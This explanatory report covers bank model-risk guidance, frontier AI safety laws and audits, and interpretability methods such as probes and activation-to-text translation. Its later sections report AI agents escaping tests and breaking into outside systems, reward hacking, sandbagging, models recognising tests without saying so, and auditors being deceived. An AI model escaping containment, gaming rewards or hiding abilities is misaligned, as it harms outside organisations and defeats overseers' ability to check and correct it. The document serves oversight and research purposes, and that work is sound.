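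The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into estimates. Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on wrong or misused estimates. A model can be accurate and still cause losses if a bank uses it for a product or market it was not designed for.

### What the 2011 guidance asked for

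The guidance called for a bank to keep an inventory of its models and subject each one to "effective challenge", meaning criticism by objective, informed people who could get the model changed. These people needed the right incentives, enough technical skill and enough standing in the bank to be heard. The guidance warned against relying on the staff who use a model, because they seldom question results that favour them.

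Validation, the formal check of a model, had three parts:

- a review of conceptual soundness, which covers the model's theory, assumptions, data and choice of variables
- ongoing monitoring, which includes comparing the model with alternatives and studying the cases in which staff overrode it
- outcomes analysis, which compares the model's predictions with what happened.

People with no stake in the result were generally supposed to do this work before the bank first used the model, and to review the model at least once a year afterwards. If they found defects too severe to fix, the bank was supposed to reject the model.

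### One credit model, step by step

Suppose a large bank owns the neural network that estimated a 31% risk of default for the car loan applicant. The table shows how the network moves through validation.

| Step | What the validator wants to know | What the validator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | What is the network for, and who is responsible for it? | Records |
| Conceptual soundness | Is there good reason to expect it to predict defaults? | An explanation of the model |
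| Sensitivity analysis | Does the estimate respond sensibly when inputs change? | Queries |
| Benchmarking | Where does it disagree with the old scorecard? | Results, then an explanation of the disagreements |
| Back-testing | Did as many borrowers default as it predicted? | Results |
| Monitoring | Are the applicants changing, and how often do staff override it? | Results and records |
| Diagnosis | If it was wrong, why? | An explanation of the model |

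Reviewing conceptual soundness is the hardest step in validating a neural network. A scorecard's designers can say why they gave points for a long credit history and cite research that supports the choice. The network's designers chose the forty inputs and the training method, but not how the network combines the inputs. The validator can review the designers' choices without an explanation of the network, but needs one to judge whether the relationships the network learned make sense.

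Sensitivity analysis can fill part of this gap. The Federal Reserve and OCC recommend changing several inputs at once because this can reveal unexpected interactions. For example, the small network with three inputs refused an applicant with a credit card, a late payment and a recent move. A validator who changes one input at a time finds that only removing the late payment leads to approval, and misses that removing both the card and the move does too. With forty inputs, a validator can test every change to two or three of them for a sample of applicants, but not every larger combination.

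Back-testing needs no explanation at all. Suppose the bank lent to 2,000 people, each with an estimated risk of 10%. If the estimates are right and the defaults are independent, the number of defaults has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of

√(2,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 13.4

About 95% of the time, between 174 and 226 of these borrowers will default. If 260 do, the network has probably underestimated the risk. But a recession can push many borrowers into default together, so 260 defaults in a bad year would be weaker evidence of that. The validator also has to check how well the network ranks applicants, because a model that gave every applicant the average risk could pass this test and be useless for choosing between them.

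Back-testing also provides little evidence about refused applicants. The bank lends only to people whose estimated risk is 20% or less, so it never finds out whether those rated at 31% would have repaid. If the network wrongly rates some group as risky, the bank may never discover the mistake from its own loan records. The bank could lend to a random 200 of the applicants rated at 31% and see whether about 62 default, but it would expect to lose money on those loans.

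Loan results also arrive late. A car loan may run for five years, but the bank will want to know much sooner whether the network works. For such cases, the guidance recommends early-warning measures, such as missed payments in the first few months, alongside back-testing. Neither can show how the network would perform in conditions that have not occurred since its launch, which is one reason to want an explanation of how it works.

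When a model fails a back-test, the bank should, under the guidance, find out whether the model lacks an important factor, combines its factors wrongly or failed by chance. A bank that cannot explain its neural network can still stop using it or retrain it, but may not know whether the retrained version has the same fault.

### The replacement of April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2, keeps most of the steps but gives banks more freedom in how they carry them out.

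| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | All, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | As often as the model's use and risks warrant |
| Conceptual soundness | Review of theory, assumptions and data | For some models, interpretability measures or benchmarking may be more practical than a review of theory |
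| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

Under the new guidance's risk-based approach, a bank first assesses how material each model is. Materiality depends on the model's exposure, such as the size of the loan portfolio it affects, and on its purpose. A model that helps meet a regulatory requirement generally counts as riskier. The bank then considers the model's inherent risk, which rises with its complexity and number of assumptions. For an immaterial model, the bank may only need to identify it and watch for changes that would make it material.

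The passage on conceptual soundness matters most for neural networks. It accepts that a review of theory may be impractical for some models, and suggests comparing them with other models as one alternative. This is realistic, but when a neural network and a bank's scorecard disagree about an applicant, the comparison does not show which is right. Validators most need help with these cases, because a bank adopts a neural network expecting it to give different and better answers than the scorecard.

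The guidance is also non-binding. It states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", though regulators may still act if poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. An examiner who finds that a bank never validated its car loan network would therefore have to argue that this was unsafe, and could not just point to the missing step.

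OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, also rescinded the agency's 2021 handbook for examiners, along with guidance from 1997 on examining credit scoring models. For models whose conceptual soundness was hard to evaluate, the handbook had called for a judgement on whether the level of explainability suited the model's use.

### Generative AI falls outside

A footnote in the 2026 guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to choose suitable controls for them under their general risk management. The guidance still covers ordinary machine learning, including the car loan network. It would not apply if the bank instead used a language model to read the application and estimate the risk, although the language model is much harder to explain. If a language model only filled in a form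 for a scorecard, the guidance would apply only to the scorecard, but a careful validator would still have to check the form.

Bankers disagree about what the exclusion means. An American Banker opinion article, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complains that the exclusion leaves bankers to sort out the problems of agentic AI themselves. A second American Banker opinion article, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that the technology is changing too fast for a fixed framework and that existing risk management expectations still apply. The second reading fits the footnote better, but general expectations do not specify what a validator should test.

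In April, the OCC said the three agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They do not appear to have issued it by early December. In September, they sought comments on proposed guidance about outside suppliers (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026), and in November they extended the comment deadline. That guidance could matter for language models, which most banks obtain from other companies.

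On 4 November, the OCC went further on its own and published *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), a framework for its examiners. The title follows an executive order that uses "super intelligence" for what US law had called artificial intelligence. The OCC says the framework is mostly meant for generative and agentic systems. It has 16 components, such as testing, human oversight and suppliers, and it covers credit decisions.

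The central idea of the OCC's framework for AI in banks is that controls should depend on the consequences of a failure. A simple program that can make payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's legal summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), lists explainability as one of nine factors that a bank might consider when it rates a use of AI, along with how easily the bank could reverse a decision and how much the system can do without approval. The framework also suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm.

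The OCC's supervisory framework is a sensible way to rank systems that nobody can fully explain. But Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework sets no enforceable standards and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

Examiners are nevertheless asking banks about AI. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June that AI had become a topic in routine examinations. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that by October three US regulators were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their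 umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners.

### The Financial Stability Institute's proposals

The Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, advises financial supervisors around the world. In September 2025 it published a paper on what supervisors should do about models that banks cannot fully explain. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) reviews rules from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. Few of these rules mention explainability, but many imply it by calling for developers to document a model's theory and logic, validators to judge whether it is sound, and senior managers to understand it well enough to challenge it.

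Current explanation methods do not reliably meet these expectations. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list familiar weaknesses, including inaccuracy, instability and the lack of an accepted way to measure whether an explanation is correct. They also cite research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once, so a complete explanation might not help a manager. With language models, the bank may also never learn what data the developer used for training.

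Strict rules would in effect bar such models from important uses. Most guidelines tell banks to scrutinise a model more closely if it is complex or affects important decisions. A neural network used for lending meets both conditions, so the guidelines require the most explanation for a model that is among the hardest to explain. The paper calls this somewhat ironic, but a bank has good reason to be most careful with an important model that it does not understand. The Emirati rules are the strictest, and say that a bank must treat a model from an outside supplier as unfit for purpose if the bank does not fully understand it.

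Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think a ban would cost too much, because complex models may measure risk better. They propose several changes:

- Supervisors would set the required level of explainability by the risk of each use, with the highest standards where a bank must justify decisions to customers or regulators, or where errors would be expensive.
- Developers would have to show how much better a complex model performs than a simpler one in a variety of scenarios.
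- A bank could use a model that falls somewhat short of the explainability standard if its performance was "unambiguously and significantly better".
- In return, the bank would need safeguards, such as frequent stability tests, human oversight, circuit breakers that stop the model in extreme conditions, and a plan for withdrawing it quickly.

The exception for better-performing models applies only if the gap in explainability is limited, but according to the paper, there is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct. Performance is easier to measure, but only on existing data or on scenarios that somebody thought of. A neural network might outperform a scorecard in ten calm years and do worse in the next crisis. The safeguards are therefore more important than the test for granting the exception, but a circuit breaker helps only if the bank can tell from the model's outputs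 that something is wrong.

### Limiting the damage to a bank's capital

Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with their own capital so that the banks can absorb losses. They allow some banks to calculate the amount with internal models, and the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has used machine learning for this. Because capital is expensive, banks have an incentive to underestimate their risks, which leaves them with too little capital. One paper suggests allowing complex models only for certain types of loan, or applying a stricter output floor.

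An output floor limits how far a model can reduce a bank's capital requirement. Suppose the regulator's standard formula gives a group of loans a risk-weighted value of €100 million, while the bank's model gives €50 million. At a capital ratio of 8%, the bank would need €8 million under the formula and €4 million under its model. Basel III, the current international standard, sets a floor for the bank's total risk-weighted value at 72.5% of the total under the formula. Applied to these loans alone, that floor would raise the requirement from €4 million to €5.8 million. A stricter floor of 85% for hard-to-explain models would raise it to €6.8 million.

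The floor works even if nobody can explain the model, and an auditor can check it with simple arithmetic. It also reduces the bank's incentive to choose an opaque model because it gives low numbers. However, the floor protects only the bank's solvency, and no comparable floor exists for a borrower whom the model wrongly refuses.

### Europe, the UK and Singapore

European supervisors have the most leverage over capital models, because banks need permission to use them. In its revised guide to internal models, published in July 2025, the European Central Bank expects machine learning models to be adequately explainable and to perform well enough to justify their complexity. EU capital rules also require estimates to be "plausible and intuitive". Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite Dutch regulators, who observed that an AI model's counterintuitive results can turn out to be more accurate. In such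 cases, a strict reading of the rule would require the bank to use the less accurate estimate.

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, set out its principles for banks' models in May 2023. The regulator describes explainability as how far people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms, and treats a lack of it as adding to the model's complexity. Opaque models therefore get closer scrutiny, but the principles do not ban them. In a 2024 survey of UK financial firms, half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from outside suppliers.

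The Monetary Authority of Singapore puts more weight on the customer. Its principles say that people affected by an AI decision should be able to ask about it, appeal it and request a review. In 2024 the authority acknowledged that there were no established methods for explaining the outputs of generative AI. In November 2025 it proposed guidelines on AI risk that cover generative AI and agents. US regulators left both out of their guidance five months later.

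A 2025 paper by the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, quoted by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, suggests that insurers could use complex AI only to challenge and refine traditional models. The car lender could likewise use the network to find late-payment patterns that the scorecard misses, then add the useful ones to the scorecard. The bank would keep some of the network's accuracy and could still explain every refusal.

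A plan for recovering from disruption caused by AI is useful even if nobody can explain the failure. Anand and colleagues report that by October 2026 the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve these plans.

### Does the regime catch bad models?

Little of the evidence is public. Examiners usually report weaknesses to the bank confidentially, and a bank has no reason to announce that its validators rejected a model, so outsiders cannot count the bad models that validation stopped.

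The best-known public case is JPMorgan Chase's loss of about $6 billion in 2012 on trades by its London office, less than two years after the 2011 guidance. The bank had just adopted a new model that roughly halved the office's measured risk, and its own reviewers had approved it. The bank's investigation found that the model ran partly on spreadsheets that staff filled in by hand, and that one formula divided by a sum instead of an average. Any competent person who checked that formula could have found the error, so the model's opacity was not the problem. The bank had validated the model, but without the effective challenge that the guidance called for.

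The credit cases offer weak evidence that supervision under this regime improves record-keeping. Goldman Sachs, a federally supervised bank, could account for the disputed Apple Card decisions, while the student loan company Earnest allegedly had weak controls and poor records. But these are only two companies, and Goldman Sachs also had far more money to spend on compliance.

The record may become harder to judge, since US regulators have recently made it harder for examiners to criticise banks. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked the regulators in October 2026 to drop these policies because of growing risks from AI. Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement* reports that the OCC has for the first time published its policy on "Matters Requiring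 Attention", the formal notices that examiners send to banks. The policy explains when examiners should send a notice, but the notices remain confidential.

Regulators could publish better evidence without naming any bank. The 2011 guidance suggested judging validators' influence partly by how often their work had led banks to change models. If regulators collected those figures and published annual totals, along with the number of models that banks rejected or withdrew, outsiders could at least tell whether validation ever stops a model.

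## Safety frameworks and independent audits of frontier developers

Bank supervisors can examine any model that matters to a bank's safety. Until recently, nobody had comparable powers over the developers of frontier models. The laws that now apply to those developers require them to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, but not to explain how their models work. From 2028, Illinois will also require an outside audit.

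A safety framework states which dangerous abilities a developer will test for, which results would require extra precautions, and what those precautions are. Suppose a developer promises to test each new model on 200 hacking exercises. If a model completes more than half, the developer promises to release it only with filters that stopped 99% of harmful requests in tests, and only after a safety committee approves. The developer can keep this promise without knowing how the model hacks, and an outsider with the right records can check whether the developer kept it.

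### Three state laws and the EU's AI Act

California's SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, according to the bill digest on CalMatters. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law as a first stage that uses standardised disclosure to gather evidence for later regulation. The law addresses catastrophic risks, meaning those that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so it does not cover harms such as an unfair loan refusal.

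According to DLA Piper (2026), New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are very similar to the Californian law in scope and substance, except for the Illinois audit requirement. SB 315 requires a developer's framework to cover risk assessment, precautions, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations and the risks from the developer's own use of its models (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The developer must also publish a report on its risk assessments when it deploys a new frontier model.

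The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classifies as posing "systemic risk", must also test the models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Companies may sign a code of practice that sets out one way to meet these duties. Those that do not sign must show that they comply by other means.

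| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with over $500 million in revenue and a model trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Same thresholds | Same thresholds | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from January 2028 | August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
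| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; the code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Regular outside audit | No | No | Every year | No, but the Commission can evaluate a model |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

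For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine equals about 26 minutes of revenue, while a fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million. The American fines are too small to deter such a company by themselves, although it might lose customers if it were publicly found to have broken its own safety promises.

None of the four laws requires a mechanistic explanation. The EU's rules come closest to the model's internals. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission, in its own evaluations, demand the weights, the source code and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission can ask for as much access as the company's own employees have. But access to the weights does not explain them, and the evaluators would still have to decide what to look for.

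### How an audit would work

In Illinois, the developer chooses its own auditor. Skadden says the developer must "retain" an independent third party, so presumably it also pays. The law has detailed rules on the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In New York City's hiring audits, one auditor never published a failing result, which suggests that such rules are needed but may not be enough.

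*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes stronger protection for auditors' independence. Auditors would disclose financial ties, standard contracts would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between auditors and developers. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Several contributors work for organisations that test AI models and might gain business from an audit requirement, but these proposals would restrict what auditors can do.

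When the European Commission evaluates a model, it appoints any outside experts itself. It must consider whether they had contracts with the developer, or any other provider, in at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to the Commission's choice.

In the hacking example, an auditor who can only query the released model can test its filters, but cannot see how the model performs without them or whether the safety committee met. To check these, the auditor needs an unfiltered version of the model, the test logs and the committee's records. The auditor should also be able to work unobserved, because a developer that records the auditor's queries could train its next model to pass the same tests. The Commission can order a developer to stop recording queries during an evaluation.

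An Illinois auditor checks compliance with the Act and assesses the company's internal controls. Since the Act requires the developer to follow its own framework, the developer will have written much of the standard used to audit it. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors also apply industry best practice and examine the whole company instead of one product. They give the example of a developer that protects its public service well but leaves its stored weights exposed. An audit of the public service alone would find good security, although someone who stole the weights could run the model without the service's filters.

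MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, written before the governor signed the bill, says that the public gets a summary of the audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend that a company's board, and in some cases a regulator, receive the full report. They also recommend that each conclusion be published with its assumptions and expire when one of them stops being true, for example because the developer has replaced the model.

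### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can reach the same favourable conclusion from very different amounts of evidence, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how confident an auditor can be. The table applies them to the promise about hacking.

| Level | Typical length | Access | What the auditor could establish | When it might be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
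| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, and a few internal documents | Whether standard tests reveal hacking ability, and whether the company's documents match its framework | Already in January 2026 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some access to internals, samples of logs, decision records and staff interviews | Whether rerunning some tests gives the reported results, and whether the committee approved the release | Early to mid-2026 |
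| AAL-3, high | Years | Full access to all models and training data, with authority to examine anything | Whether other models in the company should have had the same tests | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Whether the company is deliberately deceiving the auditor | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates are estimates from January 2026, and those for the two highest levels depended on large investments beginning soon after. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

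The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 is probably the most useful for enforcing a framework. At AAL-1, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value, so they could fail to discover that a reported committee meeting never happened. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. If a developer misreported the results of 20 of its 200 exercises, an auditor who reran 20 exercises chosen at random would have an 89% chance of including at least one misreported exercise. If the developer misreported only one, the chance would be 10%. The auditor would also have to run each exercise several times to distinguish a false report from chance variation between runs.

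An AAL-2 auditor would also check whether the audited model's outputs have the same statistical signature as those of the model customers use, in case the company has shown the auditor a better model than the one it sells. But an auditor at this level examines only samples, and Brundage and colleagues warn that audits at the lower levels are unlikely to detect fraud.

### The Commission's first questions

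Illinois audits are more than a year away, so most early enforcement concerns the EU. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to impose fines (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 companies, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), and covered security, independent testing and monitoring after release. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security questions included whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

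Those questions arose because agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into the systems of outside organisations during tests earlier in 2026. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies. The companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient. It wanted to know, among other things, whether the break-ins had affected organisations based in the EU.

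The European Commission could open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026, or the date could slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It has not found that either company broke the law. If it reaches preliminary findings, the company will have at least 21 days to respond. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is initial evidence of a violation.

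The clearest apparent breach so far is a missing report. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) writes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a repository of software packages. A regulator can confirm from its own records that a report is missing. To judge whether OpenAI had properly assessed the risk of an escape, the regulator would need the company's test plans, its records of earlier warnings and some idea of what a competent developer would have done.

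The Commission may struggle to do much of this work at once. Before the powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety.

### Are tests exempt?

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company places a model on the market. OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the break-ins happened during this kind of testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Barry Scannell, a lawyer quoted by Euronews, said the Act clearly does not cover such activity. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes.

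The Commission told Soares that developers' duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a narrower answer, saying that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase but could once an escaped model affected the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

The official's position would make the law's reach depend partly on luck. If two developers ran equally careless tests and only one agent found an open connection to a European company, the Commission could act only against that agent's developer. The broader position avoids this problem but is harder to reconcile with the exemption. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act's definition of that phrase describes a planned trial outside the laboratory, not an accidental escape onto the open internet.

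The exemption covers only work done before release, so it gives less protection to a company that tests a model it already sells. A model that the company uses only internally may not be exempt either. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies cannot assume the Act excludes models they never release. Once a company releases a model, the Commission can ask how it assessed risks during development and use an earlier escape as evidence. This last route seems the safest legally, but it works only after release, and the escapes showed that a model can do harm before then.

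The exemption also affects incident reports. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack but may not require developers to report some future incidents. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the attack.

### Enforcement in the United States

California's attorney general does not appear to have announced any fine under SB 53. This is weak evidence of compliance, because investigations may not be public and incident reports go to a state agency in confidence. The agency must start publishing anonymised annual summaries of these reports by January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

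SB 53 may not have required developers to report the 2026 break-ins. It counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the break-ins injured nobody. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A law meant to gather evidence should probably also cover serious near misses.

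American authorities have instead turned to older laws. Bot Mutiny, citing Axios, reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which used its general powers against Rite Aid's facial recognition, has demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. A nonprofit has also sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI says the case has no merit. Neither action depends on what the companies promised in their safety frameworks.

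The best-known accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. It acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous, so an auditor would have had to decide what the company had meant.

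### When a company writes its own standard

A developer could avoid such disputes by promising less. If it promises only to "test for hacking ability where appropriate", almost anything it does will comply, and an auditor can truthfully confirm that it complied. The developer can also weaken an existing promise, as long as it publishes the change and a justification. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that SB 315 encourages but does not require disclosures that match industry best practice.

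The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year, and the first reports appeared in late 2024. Cooley (2026) regards SB 315 as part of the same trend. Many of the platforms' duties are broad, such as the duty to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks. Under the EU's audit rules, each platform gives its auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. If the auditor adopts them, the audit mostly shows whether the platform meets its own definition of "effective". Gathering more evidence to reach a higher level of assurance would make the auditor more certain of the result, but it would not make the standard stricter.

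One remedy is for the law to set minimum requirements for a framework's content. The state laws specify which subjects a framework must cover, so one that ignored cybersecurity would violate SB 315, but they let the developer decide how much security is enough. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 went further and would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments agreed with the governor removed the ban.

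The EU's AI Act is stronger here because the Act itself imposes the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a company could follow its own framework perfectly and still violate the Act. But the code of practice lets signatories define which risks are acceptable, so the Commission would have to be willing to reject a definition as too weak. A fixed number in the law would be easier to enforce, but could soon be out of date. For example, a rule requiring developers to test against 200 particular hacking exercises would be little use once every new model could complete them all.

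Liability is another remedy, because a victim's claim need not depend on the framework. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that Congress is considering a discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Under such a rule, a company whose systems an agent had broken into would mainly have to show what the agent did and what damage followed, and server logs can often establish both. The company would not need an explanation of the model. By contrast, victims have no right to sue under SB 315.

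Liability works less well for the largest harms. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion faces a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer can lose only its $100 billion, so its own expected loss is $100 million. It would have too little reason to spend more than that on prevention. Insurance could help if the law required developers to buy it, but insurers would then want to check developers' safety, which would again require audits.

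The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators would not depend on the developer for fees and could see its unreleased models, where the 2026 break-ins began. The draft would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

Two other proposals in Congress differ mainly in how much they would require before release. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval for each advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place. None had become law by early December 2026.

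Experience in banking suggests that on-site evaluators can still miss problems. The OCC had about 65 examiners working inside JPMorgan Chase at the time of its London trading losses in 2012, but the bank had not told them everything, and they did not follow up on some of the warnings they did receive. Evaluators inside an AI company would need the right to see every model and test log without asking, and a written rule on which results require them to stop a release.

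## Inspecting a model's internals without a complete explanation

An auditor who has no complete explanation of a frontier model can still look inside it for particular things. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December 2026, explains why Anthropic's interpretability team now works mostly in this way. The team used to aim for a full account of a network's mechanisms, which would split the network into understandable components and describe how they interact. That has proved difficult, but the team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are based on tools that do this, though the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

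### Probes

As a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate whether some property is present, such as dishonesty. The simplest kind is linear:

p = σ(w·a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w gives each one a weight, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Researchers label some examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, and adjust w and b until p is high for one group and low for the other. They then test the probe on examples left out of training. They don't need to know how the model computes its answers, as long as some pattern in the activations correlates with the property.

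*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score by cheating. It also reports probes that detect the cheating in real time. The signal is useful to an auditor, but it is weaker evidence than the title suggests, because the probes might respond to something that often occurs alongside cheating, such as a task with no honest solution.

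*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by the UK's AISI and its partners in which a probe for deception correctly flagged a model that was hiding its abilities. The probe also flagged harmless models, because the team that built them had given them odd habits such as overusing double negatives.

False alarms matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a probe catches 90% of cheating runs and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If 1,000 runs in a million involve cheating, the probe flags 900 of them, along with 9,990 honest runs. Only about 8% of its alarms are correct. That is good enough for choosing which transcripts a person should read, but not for penalising a developer based on one alarm.

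### Turning activations into text

A probe can find only what somebody trained it to find. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed a more open-ended method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It uses two language models, both initially copies of the model under study. The first, V, turns an activation a into a written description. The second, R, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for making R(V(a)) close to a.

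A good reconstruction shows that the description carries information about the activation, but the description may still be false, because the training does not reward sentences for being true or even readable. In principle, the two models could develop a private code in which the choice of adjectives carries the information and the sentences mean nothing.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked the descriptions in other ways. They found, for example, that the descriptions revealed a user's gender or occupation when the context implied it, and that they became more informative during training for all three Claude models in the study. Anthropic also used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the activations indicated that the model had recognised a test without writing that it had. The researchers confirmed these findings with independent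 methods, such as varying the prompts. An outside auditor should probably insist on the same kind of confirmation before relying on a translated activation.

A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, picks out the concepts that a middle layer represents. If someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the lens might show "Texas" before the model answers "Austin". Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, 2026) modified the lens by sorting activations into groups and largely discarding the groups that gave poor readings. In their tests, the new version found such intermediate steps more reliably.

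### Changing the activations

Probes and translations can show that a model represents something, but not that the representation affects the output. To test that, researchers change the activations while the model is running and see whether the output changes.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025, *Circuits Updates*) used this method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku withholds information. They wrote 129 questions with two possible answers each, and the model answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user meant harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing.

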